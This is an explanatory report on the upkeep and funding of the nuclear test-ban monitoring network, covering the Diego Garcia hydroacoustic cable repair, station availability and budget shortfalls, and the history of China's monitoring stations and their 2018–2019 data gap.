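The cable ship *Teneo* loaded its equipment in Singapore and sailed by way of Sri Lanka. The break was nearly 2 kilometres down, far too deep for divers, so the crew lowered a cut-and-hold grapnel, an anchor-like tool that catches a cable, cuts it and grips one end. Thrusters held the ship in position against the waves and currents. The crew had to catch the cable on both sides of the break and succeeded on the first attempt each time, which CTBTO says is unusual. It credits a detailed map of the seabed and an experienced crew.

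The crew first brought up the end leading to the triplet and connected it to test equipment on board. The hydrophones responded, and their data were good. Without working hydrophones, there would have been little point in mending the cable. The crew lowered this end back to the seabed, then recovered and tested the end leading to shore.

Technicians spliced new, better-armoured cable to the shoreward end, joining fibres barely thicker than a human hair and sealing the joint against water pressure. The ship laid the new cable back towards the triplet, where the technicians made a second joint. Meanwhile, a team on Diego Garcia tested the shore equipment and rehearsed with artificial data.

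On 17 June 2026 the shore team received signals from the northern triplet for the first time since 2014, and they reached Vienna within minutes. They included whale song and the sound of earthquakes. The operation took just over a month, including the voyage. The CTBTO says all 11 hydroacoustic stations are now fully operational, the first time this has been true of any of the four monitoring technologies.

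### HA03 and HA04

HA03 is on Robinson Crusoe Island, about 670 kilometres west of mainland Chile. On 27 February 2010 it recorded a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, and the tsunami that followed destroyed the station and devastated the island's main settlement. According to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*, rebuilding took four years and cost over $20 million. The first new data reached Vienna on 2 March 2014, the same month that HA08 lost its northern triplet.

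The rebuilt station's cable crosses the same shore as the old one, in a bay where fishing boats, cruise ships and cargo ships could catch it with their anchors. A buoy with a flashing light therefore marks its route. Haralabus and colleagues recommend that divers routinely inspect the iron pipe that protects the cable from the surf.

France's HA04, at the Crozet Islands in the stormy southern Indian Ocean, was certified on 19 June 2017 after nearly 20 years of work (CTBTO, 2017). CTBTO calls the final project a "re-establishment", which implies that an earlier installation had failed. CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* announced a pledge of up to $25.5 million for the project. That equals about 18 per cent of the Commission's 2025 budget, which helps explain why these projects depend on donors.

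The installation itself was quick. A French ship surveyed the seabed in February 2016, and the cable ship *Decisive* arrived from Cape Town on 20 December. CTBTO's *Completing the hydroacoustic network* describes hurricane-force winds, with freezing rain, snow or hail almost every day. The ship had to shelter during the work, but the crew had both triplets in place by 30 December, and the system passed provisional acceptance on 6 January. The last member of the shore team got back to Vienna after 52 days.

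The bad weather delayed the work by a few days, while preparation and fundraising took years, as they did at Diego Garcia. HA03 was back sooner, although the damage was far worse. One likely reason is that the tsunami had knocked out the entire station, which made the repair seem more urgent than if one triplet had still been working.

### British territory, American operator

Haralabus and colleagues list HA08 as a British station "operated by the USA", which has a military base on Diego Garcia. Britain administers the island as part of the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claims. In a 2019 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that Britain had unlawfully separated the archipelago from Mauritius before independence. It also called Britain's continued administration "a wrongful act", in a passage the Mauritian political party LALIT quotes.

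On 22 May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos archipelago and Britain extensive rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years. The treaty is not in force. The Institute for Security Studies' *Mauritius* (2026) reports that the necessary legislation failed to pass in the British Parliament after the United States withdrew its support. In September 2026 Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the deal could not go ahead without American backing (Melley, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, 2026).

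By November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to "recast the arrangement", though Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reports that it was unclear how he would do so. Le Mauricien's *Chagos : un ultimatum diplomatique avant fin décembre* (2026) reports that Britain and Mauritius have agreed to draw up a joint roadmap by the end of December.

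For now the dispute makes little practical difference to the station. Britain is still the responsible state, and the United States still runs the station. The two governments paid for the repair together even though they disagreed about the islands' future in early 2026. The Commission was also renovating RN66, a radionuclide station in the same archipelago, in 2025 despite the dispute.

A transfer of sovereignty need not change this either. The test ban treaty allows a state to take responsibility for a station outside its own territory, so Britain could presumably keep HA08 under a long lease. Handing responsibility to Mauritius would be harder. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' positions on nuclear weapons, urges Mauritius to adhere to the treaty, which suggests that Mauritius has not joined. If so, Mauritius would have no duties towards the station even after the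 treaty enters into force, unless it accepted them separately. Access to Diego Garcia also depends on the military authorities there, whoever holds sovereignty.

### A sealed system or replaceable parts

Designers planned for the hydrophone stations' underwater equipment to last 20 years without maintenance. A ship lays each triplet of hydrophones as one continuous string, a method that Lawrence and colleagues call highly efficient and reliable. But engineers cannot replace a failed hydrophone or digitizer without replacing the whole triplet.

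In 2026 the median age of the hydrophone stations was 20 years, so many have reached their design life. This doesn't mean they are about to fail. Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz, in *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*, expect the parts to last for very different periods:

| Part | Expected life | Main dangers | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
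| Electronics on shore | About 5 years | Ageing, power surges | Replace regularly |
| Cable | Well over 40 years | Anchors, fishing, surf, underwater landslides | Inspect near the shore, repair after a break |
| Triplet | More than 25 to 30 years | Landslides, fishing, strain from currents | Replace only after it fails |

Running the underwater parts until they fail makes sense when outside events are the main danger. A landslide will break a new cable as readily as an old one, so replacing a healthy cable early would waste money. But breakdowns are then unpredictable, and someone has to find a ship and a great deal of money at short notice. At HA08, this policy avoided the cost of a new triplet but left the old one useless for 12 years.

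CTBTO cites the repair as a reason to mend old stations rather than replace them, "provided the resources are there when they are needed". HA08 supports this, but the repair depended on the northern triplet's survival. That triplet also spent nearly half its life without power, so it is weaker evidence of how the electronics age in use than the southern triplet, which has run since 2000.

The Secretariat has been working on a compromise called the hybrid modular design. A ship would still lay the triplet in one string, but the main parts would have wet-mate connectors, plugs that can be joined and separated underwater. If a part failed, a remotely operated vehicle would unplug it and fit a new one. Each connector could also leak or corrode, so the design must be shown to work for a long time in deep water.

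Modular parts would help with a failure like the one at Ascension Island, where a single hydrophone stopped working. They would have helped less at Diego Garcia, because the cable broke 189 kilometres from shore and a ship would have had to splice it anyway. A connector between the cable and the hydrophone triplet could still help by letting engineers replace either one without disturbing the other.

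The Secretariat set out its technical needs for possible suppliers before a meeting in September 2026. It listed cable repair as an ordinary service, even though one cable, at HA11, reaches a depth of about 5,200 metres, but warned that repairing a failed hydrophone or digitizer in deep water might need further development. It also wanted a prototype of a next-generation station and trials of distributed acoustic sensing, which uses the optical fibre as a row of sensors.

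The modular system was not yet operational in 2025 and needed more testing. Once it passes those tests, the Secretariat may consider introducing some modular parts the next time an underwater system fails and needs repair.

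## Running and paying for stations: the auxiliary seismic network and the rest

Monitoring stations need repairs all the time, though most cost far less than splicing a cable on the ocean floor. Under the treaty's funding rules, host states pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, and the Commission pays to run the rest.

The Commission pays to authenticate and send an auxiliary station's data. Its regular budget therefore typically covers the computer that runs the standard station interface and supporting devices such as a backup power supply, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). The host maintains everything else, including the seismometer. If the seismometer breaks and the host can't afford to fix it, the Commission still pays for the data link even though there is no seismic data to send.

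The negotiators presumably thought this fair because most of the proposed auxiliary stations already existed. A country that already ran a station for earthquake research could be expected to keep paying for it. That reasoning is weaker for a host with little money for seismology.

### The operator's contract

Station operators do the daily work, often far from towns and roads. According to CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on IMS operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 October 2015* (2015), lightning is a common cause of outages, and some sites have no reliable mains power.

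At most of the stations that the Commission funds, the operator works under a post-certification contract, in which the Commission pays for operation and maintenance and the operator provides an agreed set of services. The Secretariat has been standardizing these services, and by 2025 it had introduced standard operation and maintenance plans at 141 stations. CTBTO says the plans keep costs reasonable while leaving enough money for proper upkeep.

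In August 2025 these contracts covered 170 certified stations and noble gas systems. The Secretariat had certified 208 by then, not counting auxiliary stations, so 38 had no such contract. Some states pay for this work themselves, which explains at least part of the difference. Agreeing on terms can also be difficult, as it was with Chinese operators.

The G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries, want to lower the cost of running stations, including these contracts. They have an interest in this because all signatories share the bill. But if Marty is right that the operator's skill and speed of response matter most for data availability, cheaper contracts could reduce availability by leaving stations with fewer or less experienced staff.

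### Finding and repairing faults

The IDC usually notices a fault from the data or their absence, and the Secretariat uses software to track each incident until it is resolved. Two donated programs now help, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). NORSAR's program checks how well seismic stations are working, and one from France's atomic energy commission automatically assesses the quality of a station's data.

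The operator then looks for the cause, with advice from Secretariat engineers, who increasingly monitor and control stations remotely. If the operator needs a part, the Secretariat can send a spare or buy one. For harder problems, it sends its own staff, a contractor or the manufacturer. Secretariat staff also train the local operators during every visit so the operators can do more of the next repair themselves.

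The CTBTO reports that more than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support in 2025. Secretariat staff or contractors visited 18 of them to prevent breakdowns, find faults or get equipment working again. The Secretariat also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that could no longer function properly or were at risk of failing. The stations included some in wealthy host states such as Australia, Canada, Japan and Spain.

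The communications network was available 99.6 per cent of the time in 2025, excluding sites with long power cuts or maintenance work. Most lost data are therefore probably lost at the station rather than on the link to Vienna.

### Availability in 2024

The table compares CTBTO's averages for certified stations with the requirement of 98 per cent, or 95 per cent for radionuclide stations, and converts both into days.

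| Network | Who pays to run it | Data availability | Days lost per station | Days allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrasound | Commission | 97.54% | 9 | 7 |
| Radionuclide (particulates) | Commission | 95.53% | 16 | 18 |
| Primary seismic | Commission | 87.82% | 45 | 7 |
| Radionuclide (noble gas) | Commission | 87.32% | 46 | 18 |
| Hydroacoustic | Commission | 84.52% | 57 | 7 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Host state | 84.14% | 58 | 7 |

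Only the particulate stations met their requirement, though the infrasound stations came close. The auxiliary seismic stations lost about eight times as much as they were allowed.

The auxiliary network's average doesn't show how the lost time was spread across stations. It would be the same if all 110 certified stations had each lost 58 days, or if 17 had provided no data all year and the rest had worked almost perfectly. The first case would weaken the network slightly everywhere, while the second could leave large gaps in coverage in particular regions.

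### Is host funding to blame?

The hydroacoustic network, which the Commission pays for, did almost exactly as badly as the auxiliary network, so the rule that hosts pay for auxiliary stations probably doesn't explain the auxiliary network's result.

The broken cable at Diego Garcia accounts for some of the hydroacoustic loss. If the Secretariat counted HA08 as half available, the break lowered the average for the 11 stations by 4.5 percentage points. Without the break, average availability would have been about 89 per cent, which still means about 40 lost days per station over a year.

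Primary seismic stations are a fairer comparison because they use similar instruments for a similar job. They lost 45 days each, about 13 fewer than the auxiliary stations, which exceeded their allowance by 51 days. So if Commission funding had brought the auxiliary stations up to the primary stations' level, it would have removed only about a quarter of the excess.

This estimate is rough and could be too low. Primary stations have problems that maintenance funding doesn't solve. If a station sends no data all year because its host has stopped transmission, and the Secretariat includes it in the average for 45 stations, that average falls by 2.2 points, the equivalent of every station losing eight days. Well-run auxiliary stations raise the auxiliary average and obscure how badly the others perform. The funding rule may therefore seriously harm a minority of stations even though it accounts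 for little of the network's overall performance.

### Stations without a larger network behind them

CTBTO says the rule is a significant challenge for auxiliary stations in developing countries if the stations don't belong to a parent network (a larger group of stations maintained together) with an established maintenance programme. The US Geological Survey, for example, helps run a number of auxiliary stations, and their operators had a joint training session in Vienna in 2025.

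An institute that runs many stations can maintain them more easily because breakdowns at any one station are rare. Suppose a digitizer fails once every ten years. An institute with 50 stations can expect five failures a year, so it makes sense to keep spares and employ a technician who can fit them. A host with a single station would need a spare only once a decade, and by then the technician may have left and the manufacturer may have stopped making that model.

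In 2025 the Secretariat got three auxiliary stations working again. Two of them, AS40 at Lembang and AS41, are in Indonesia and needed recovery visits and urgent equipment purchases. Italy and the European Union paid for maintenance and operational work, and Indonesia's geophysical agency helped on site at Lembang. Both stations then resumed sending data to Vienna.

CTBTO notes that data from these stations also go to Indonesian data centres and help strengthen the country's tsunami warning system, which gives Indonesia its own reason to keep them working. The stations still needed foreign money, so a national agency and a local use for the data are not always enough to keep a station running. The Secretariat planned further work on the remaining Indonesian stations in 2026. The facility agreement that entered into force in 2025 should make it easier to import parts.

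The third station, AS57 at Borovoye in Kazakhstan, resumed operations in 2025, before the project to replace its equipment was finished. Kazakhstan, like Germany, Italy and the EU, gives money for auxiliary stations in developing countries and countries in transition, so it may have paid for some of the work at Borovoye.

Other stations needed help before or after a failure. The Secretariat took steps to stabilize AS7 in Bangladesh, AS97 in Senegal and AS100 in Sri Lanka, and planned more work there in 2026. It also bought equipment for AS7 and for stations in Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

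This support is useful but small and hard to plan around. The EU (2026) told the Commission in June that it had given more than €36 million since 2006. That is about €1.8 million a year, or a little over 1 per cent of the Commission's annual budget, and it also pays for training, inspection equipment and other things. A seismic station needs electricity and a technician every year, but donors can change their priorities from one year to the next.

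The signatories are considering whether to treat auxiliary stations differently. At the request of their technical body, the Secretariat published a preliminary estimate in 2025 of what the stations need and what that would cost. It also asked operators for up-to-date lists of their equipment. Moving more of the cost to the regular budget would help the poorest hosts, whose stations produce data for everybody. But the treaty assigns these costs to the hosts, and the Commission is already struggling to pay for the stations it is responsible for.

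### Replacing old equipment

The Secretariat has extended the life of major equipment and postponed replacing it, but CTBTO says using equipment beyond its useful life is not viable. It gives priority to replacing parts that often fail or whose failure would put a station out of action for a long time, and leaves sturdier parts in place past their planned retirement.

The Commission spread its 62 renovation projects of 2025 very unevenly:

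| Network | Certified at end of 2025 | Projects in 2025 | Projects as share of certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 45 | 12 | 27% |
| Infrasound | 54 | 14 | 26% |
| Radionuclide (particulates) | 73 | 18 | 25% |
| Radionuclide (noble gas) | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 4 | 4% |

The list leaves out the HA08 repair, which was still in preparation. The Commission was renovating at least a quarter of the stations in each network it pays to run, except the hydroacoustic network, but only 4 per cent of the auxiliary stations. The funding rule seems to affect renovation much more than availability. Some hosts and parent networks probably replace their own equipment without a Commission project, so the real gap is likely to be smaller. A host that can't do this may have a station that works today but nobody committed to paying for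 its replacement.

The renovations may also partly explain the poor result for primary seismic stations. Equipment due for replacement is more likely to fail, and a station may have to stop sending data during the work.

In 2025 the Commission completed ten projects at facilities it pays to run. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to complete a project at every one of these facilities, excluding the hydroacoustic stations. That is a long time for outdoor electronics, though one year is a poor basis for an estimate because many projects were still under way. The Commission's fund for installing and upgrading stations spent $23.5 million in 2025, about 15 per cent of the Commission's total spending.

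### A flat budget for 2026 and 2027

In 2023 the Secretariat proposed to deal with the ageing network in two stages, the first covering 2024 and 2025. For the second, its staff estimated costs from the age and expected life of each station's equipment, and worked out an "optimal" funding scenario and variations on it. In November 2024 Robert Floyd, who heads the Secretariat, urged the signatories to agree on a plan in 2025, in time for the next two-year budget. He said in an opening statement published by CTBTO (2024) that staying at the current level of funding "won't work" and would put the network at high risk.

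In November 2025 the signatories still adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027. If prices rose by, say, 3 per cent a year, the $139.3 million budget would buy about $4 million less in 2026 than in 2025, and about $8 million less in 2027.

Two measures reduced the effect of the budget cut on the stations. Australia noted that the Secretariat had moved a significant amount of the reduced budget towards sustaining the network. The signatories also gave up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 that would otherwise have been returned to them, and assigned $9.9 million of it to the same purpose. But the surplus is one-time funding, and the equipment will keep ageing after 2027.

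By May 2026 the EU (2026) was warning of growing "technical debt", meaning postponed work that often costs more to do later. The signatories had not agreed on an update to the 2027 budget by their June meeting. In July the Secretariat presented a revised version, which the EU supported.

### Late payments

Unpaid contributions make a flat budget a bigger problem. At the end of 2025, signatories still owed about 16 per cent of that year's contributions. If the contributions were meant to cover the whole budget, the shortfall was about $22 million, more than twice the surplus money set aside for the stations.

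The United States probably accounts for much of the gap. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists it among 20 states that had paid only part of their dues by 31 December, while 104 had paid in full. The list doesn't give amounts, but The Washington Times (2007) put the American share of the budget at nearly a quarter. If the share is still close to that, unpaid American dues could explain the whole gap.

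By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's contributions in full and 27 had paid in part, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States was in neither group. China and Russia had paid in part, but both had paid the previous year's contributions in full by the end of that year, so they may have been paying in instalments.

The United States has fallen behind on its payments before, and in May 2007 it lost its vote in the Commission after accumulating $38 million in arrears since 2002. Officials in Vienna warned at the time that they could not complete the network without the money, and that other countries might follow the American example. Losing a vote is a mild penalty for a country of that size and provides no money for repairs.

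The current shortage worsened during 2026. In May the Secretariat was still considering measures to deal with it. By late August it had put some into effect, and the G-77 and China described the situation as a "liquidity crisis".

States disagree about where any cuts should fall. The EU (2026) wants the monitoring network to keep its priority, while the G-77 and China want a balance between the network, the IDC and preparations for on-site inspections. Norway (2026) opposes cutting everything by the same proportion and prefers to look for savings that leave the network's capabilities intact, but accepts that "difficult choices may become unavoidable".

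So far the shortage has had little visible effect on the data. In the first half of 2026, data availability rose for auxiliary seismic, hydroacoustic and noble gas systems, fell for infrasound and particulate stations, and hardly changed for primary seismic stations. This is only mildly reassuring, because a station with worn-out equipment can deliver nearly all its data until something breaks.

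## China: from no data to six certified stations

China's stations sent no data to Vienna for years, and neither old equipment nor unpaid contributions can explain why. By August 2013, nine of the 11 planned stations were finished and a tenth was being installed. The ten cost about $11 million, according to CTBTO's *China’s Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013), and none was connected to the IDC. At least one was already working in 2011, when the radionuclide station at Lanzhou, in Gansu province, measured radioactivity from the Fukushima accident. Its operator said in CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) that the data had helped to inform local people.

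Data from China's stations began to reach Vienna in January 2014, stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. The Secretariat has now certified six of them.

### The 12 facilities

China is to host 11 stations and one laboratory. The table lists their status from CTBTO's *Country Profiles* and certification dates from announcements made at the time.

| Code | Place | Type | Status | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
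| PS12 | Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified | 27 November 2017 |
| PS13 | Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified | 27 November 2017 |
| AS20 | Baijiatuan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed | – |
| AS21 | Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed | – |
| AS22 | Sheshan (Shanghai) | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification process launched October 2025 | – |
| AS23 | Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification process launched October 2025 | – |
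| IS15 | Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction | – |
| IS16 | Kunming | Infrasound | Certified | 2025 |
| RN20 | Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified | 8 December 2017 |
| RN21 | Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified | December 2016 |
| RN22 | Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified | 13 September 2017 |
| RL6 | Beijing | Laboratory | Planned | – |

The six certified stations are all of types that the Commission pays to run. China has to pay for its four auxiliary stations itself, and none of them is certified. At the end of 2025, only seven auxiliary stations across the network were installed but not certified, so China apparently had more than half of them. Running costs are unlikely to be the obstacle for a country as rich as China, but the Commission has less to offer when negotiating over a station it doesn't fund.

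CTBTO lists China's facility agreement as "to be concluded". Without that agreement, any Chinese commitment to send data before the treaty enters into force has to come from narrower agreements, such as the contracts for individual stations.

### Conflicting reports from 2002

Chinese seismologists had worked with foreign partners long before the treaty. In 1983, the US Geological Survey (USGS) and China's State Seismological Bureau agreed to jointly install nine digital seismograph stations in China.

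It is less clear what China sent to the test ban network before 2014. In March 2002 Reuters reported, citing US officials and diplomatic sources, that China and Iran had stopped providing complete or timely data in recent months. According to the summary in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 08 March, 2002* (2002), China, Iran and several other countries disliked having to commit millions of dollars to the network when the treaty might never take effect. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO Marks Fifth Anniversary* (2002) mentions a different alleged motive, anger at the US stance on arms control.

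These reports are hard to reconcile with CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014), which states that none of China's stations had a connection to the IDC before 2013. Both could be true if the earlier data travelled by another route. North and Stead report that the experimental data centre in Virginia received data from more than 200 facilities worldwide, and that Vienna took over its work only in February 2000. Some existing Chinese seismic stations may have kept supplying data informally while the new ones had no proper link, but this is a guess. The Reuters sources may also have been imprecise. They were unnamed, whereas the head of the Secretariat spoke openly about the missing Iranian data.

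CTBTO's *Annual Report 2001* (2022) describes a "growing concern" about finished stations that could not be connected, either because their satellite terminals had licensing problems or because the host's own subnetwork was not ready. The Secretariat could not sign a testing contract with a station's operator until the station had a link, and it could not certify the station without testing. CTBTO doesn't name the countries, but China may have been one of them, since it now has such a subnetwork.

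At a conference in November 2001, China saw no reason for optimism about the treaty's entry into force, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ‘Pillar’ of System Controlling Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The following April, a Chinese official called for an international environment in which countries could trust and support the treaty, China Daily (2002) reported.

Technical cooperation still continued. In June 2002 China became the first signatory to host a full training course for station operators, with sessions in Beijing and at the new stations at Hailar and Guangzhou. CTBTO (2022) also records that an experimental noble gas system was installed in China that year. If the government was withholding data in protest, it did so selectively, since it still let the Secretariat build stations and train people on its territory.

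### The agreement of 2013 and the first certificates

By 2013 the Secretariat and the Chinese authorities had spent two years discussing what the CTBTO calls "technical and other issues" with the data. Lassina Zerbo became head of the Secretariat that summer and went to China within days. He met the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and Zhang Yulin, a deputy head of the military's General Armament Department, which oversaw technical cooperation with the CTBTO. The two sides agreed in the meeting with Zhang to go ahead with sending data.

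Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) reported that the agreement covered ten sites and that observers, correctly, did not take it as a sign that China would ratify the treaty. In 2003 China's ambassador in Vienna had promised that the government would "do its utmost" to complete ratification at an early date, according to Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*. By September 2013 a senior Chinese diplomat promised only to "push forward the deliberation process", according to Arms Control Association's *Foreign Ministers Urge Action on CTBT*.

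That month, Chinese station managers attended a two-day training course in Vienna. Much of it covered how to conclude testing contracts, according to CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*. Data from stations that CTBTO called "key" began arriving on 1 January 2014, less than five months after the agreement.

Certification took much longer. The Secretariat certified RN21 at Lanzhou in December 2016, almost three years after the first data. At that point, only RN21 and five other stations were sending data regularly, out of the ten sites in the 2013 agreement. The Secretariat certified four more stations in 2017, two seismic and two radionuclide. CTBTO's *2017* (2017) notes that all four filled important gaps in geographical coverage.

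Infrasound station IS16 at Kunming took even longer. Zerbo attended a ceremony for its installation in August 2013, and the Secretariat expected the work to be finished in 2014. The certificate must date from the second half of 2025, because CTBTO counted only one new certification, AS92, between mid-2023 and the end of June 2025. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, presented the certificate in Beijing on 24 October, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025). It was China's first new certificate in almost eight years.

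### The route through Beijing

Hailar and Lanzhou each have an array of nine seismic sensors. A central recording facility at each site collects the data and sends it to Vienna through an independent subnetwork at the Chinese National Data Centre in Beijing. The treaty allows this, and China is presumably one of the eight signatories that manage their own part of the communications network.

The arrangement lets officials in Beijing stop the data from both arrays at a single point, without contacting anyone at the stations. They can also delay the data or study them before staff in Vienna can. The stations' digital signatures make it much harder to alter the data unnoticed, but they cannot ensure that the data arrive. If the data stop in Beijing, staff in Vienna cannot tell from the missing data alone whether a computer failed or an official ordered the stop.

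A direct satellite link would remove less of this control than it might seem to. Satellite terminals need national licences, as the Secretariat had discovered by 2001. The stations' operators are also Chinese public bodies:

- The Institute of Geophysics of the China Seismological Bureau worked with the Secretariat to establish the two seismic arrays.
- Disease control agencies run the radionuclide stations in Beijing and Lanzhou.
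- A provincial radiation monitoring centre runs the one in Guangzhou.

The government could tell each station to stop transmitting because the stations are in China. Routing the data through Beijing only makes a nationwide stop quicker to carry out.

The data centre also gives the stations technical support, according to one of the trainees in Vienna. Randy Bell, the head of the IDC, expected the data to help China with disaster response and research, which gives Chinese agencies their own reason to want a working system.

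### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

At the end of January 2018 Zerbo visited China again to celebrate the new certificates. Wang Yi committed China to further certifications, according to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*. But later that year all five certified stations stopped sending data to Vienna, and they didn't resume until August 2019, more than a year later.

The gap attracted public attention in April 2020, when the US State Department released a summary of its annual report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. The department expressed concern about whether China was keeping to a "zero-yield" standard, which the United States takes to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Its reasons included excavation and the use of explosive containment chambers at the Lop Nur test site, possible preparations to use the site all year, and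 China's "blocking the flow of data" from its monitoring stations.

The Secretariat gave a different account of these events. Its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that transmission "was interrupted" in 2018, once the Secretariat had finished testing and certifying the stations. She added that in August 2019 the Secretariat and the Chinese operators finished negotiating post-certification contracts, under which the Commission pays for a station's operation, and all five stations resumed transmission. The Washington Examiner's *US concerned China may be secretly conducting nuclear tests* adds that she denied any interruption since September 2019.

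The two accounts agree on the main facts, including that the data resumed in August 2019, but disagree about why the data stopped. The full State Department report was more careful than the accusation suggests. It acknowledged other, more plausible explanations for the missing data, and said only that the United States could not rule out activities at the test site that were inconsistent with the standard. *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020), from CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that most of the findings on Chinese testing belonged to a category of concerns on which the US government could not reach a determination.

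The full report also wrongly dated the certification of the stations to 2018, although the Secretariat had certified the last of the five in December 2017. It accused China of "frequently" blocking data but gave details of only one interruption.

China rejected the allegations. On 16 April 2020 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China supported the treaty, was committed to its testing moratorium and had made important contributions to the Commission's work. He criticized the United States for refusing to pursue ratification and for saying it was ready to resume underground tests. Tate (2020) reports that he also called the allegations groundless. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that Fu Cong, who headed the ministry's arms control department, later posted a list of things that the American report had left out, including American withdrawals from several agreements.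 In the quoted remarks, neither official explained why the data stopped.

### How far the contracts explain the gap

The contract explanation has good support. It comes from the organization that was negotiating with the operators, and the data came back in the month the negotiations ended. It also fits how certification works. A station sends data under a testing contract during its trial, and if the trial ends without a new contract, the operator may have no paid obligation to continue.

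Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, goes further and calls the interruptions part of the normal process of certifying stations. This is too generous, because the spokeswoman said the data stopped after certification, and an interruption of more than a year at every certified station in a country is hardly routine. The dates also make the interruptions hard to explain by expired contracts alone. RN21 was certified in December 2016 and the other stations between September and December 2017. If each operator had stopped when its own testing contract ran out, RN21 would probably have stopped sending data well before the rest.

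Stations run by several different operators had all stopped sending data by the summer of 2018, and all resumed in August 2019. This suggests that somebody coordinated the stop, or at least that China was negotiating for all the stations together. A coordinated stop could still be part of a contract dispute, since a government can withhold data to get better terms. In that case, "blocked" and "interrupted during negotiations" would both be accurate.

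The suspicion of a hidden test has much weaker support. Shutting down a radionuclide station at Guangzhou, on the southern coast, would do very little to hide a small explosion at Lop Nur, in the far northwest, and a long gap at every station was bound to be noticed. But switching off only the stations nearest the test site would have looked even more suspicious, so the fact that every station stopped doesn't prove that the reason was innocent.

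Later American reporting does not strengthen the case. In 2019 the Trump administration concluded that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, the year the data stopped. The State Department's 2021 report repeated neither this claim nor the charge about data, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). Omitting the data charge means little, because the report covered 2020, after transmission had resumed. ThePrint reports that the United States has since alleged a Chinese test on 22 June 2020, which China denies, but that was ten months after the data gap ended.

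Public evidence shows that the stations stopped sending data, roughly when they stopped, and that contracts and data arrived together. It does not show who ordered the stop, which terms were in dispute or whether the instruments kept recording. If the Chinese data centre stored signed recordings from 2018 and 2019, China could still hand them over, and experts could check that nobody had altered them. Neither the Secretariat's statement nor the American report mentions whether this has happened. Recovered data would not rule out a very small test, which the stations could have missed, but it would remove much of the suspicion that the gap caused.

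### Why the delay lasted so long

Concern about sovereignty probably affected how China took part more than whether it did. China objected to closer monitoring of Lop Nur during the negotiations in Geneva, and it later routed data from the seismic arrays to Vienna through its own data centre. It has had no facility agreement for three decades. Yet it let a foreign organization build stations on its soil, and it eventually sent the data without changing its legal position. A constant concern about sovereignty can't explain why China began sending data in 2014 rather than 2004.

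China's failure to ratify the treaty does not explain the change either. It gives China a legal argument for withholding data, but China still had not ratified when it started transmitting in 2014. The United States also has not ratified, yet the Secretariat was certifying American stations by 2000. Cooperation is optional for states that have not ratified, so something else must determine whether they cooperate.

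The military's role is easier to connect to the timing. The agreement on data was reached at a meeting with the General Armament Department, not the foreign ministry. Zhang Yulin was still the Secretariat's counterpart in 2018, by then as a deputy head of the Central Military Commission's equipment department. Floyd also met defence officials in October 2025, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). The military evidently had to approve the arrangement, so it could have delayed the data, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The department may just as well have pushed the project through.

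The most speculative explanation is that China withheld data to bargain with Washington. The reports of 2002 and the Chinese statements around that time fit this quite well, since the US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 and the new administration had stopped supporting the Commission's work on inspections. The 2018 interruption also began in the year the United States announced it would not seek ratification. But if China was bargaining, it is odd that it started sending data in 2014, and resumed in 2019, without getting ratification or any other obvious concession.

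Contract terms are the only cause that a party to the negotiations has named, and they best explain the gap in 2018 and 2019. For the earlier years, the best guess is a combination of unfinished communications, a military in no hurry to approve data transfer, and a treaty that seemed unlikely to enter into force. With no deadline or penalty, each of these could cause years of delay without a firm refusal.

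### Did the Secretariat's efforts make the difference?

During the years when China's stations were not connected, the Secretariat helped build them, trained their operators and held talks about the data. Zerbo then chose China for his first official visit and met the military department that oversaw the cooperation. The agreement followed at once, and the training on testing contracts dealt with the next step.

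The 2013 visit is the most likely to have changed something, because it came before the agreement. However, the talks had already been going on for two years and may have been nearly finished. China also had a new president and a new foreign minister, who both took office that March. A new official in Vienna may have given both sides a convenient occasion to announce something Beijing was ready to do anyway.

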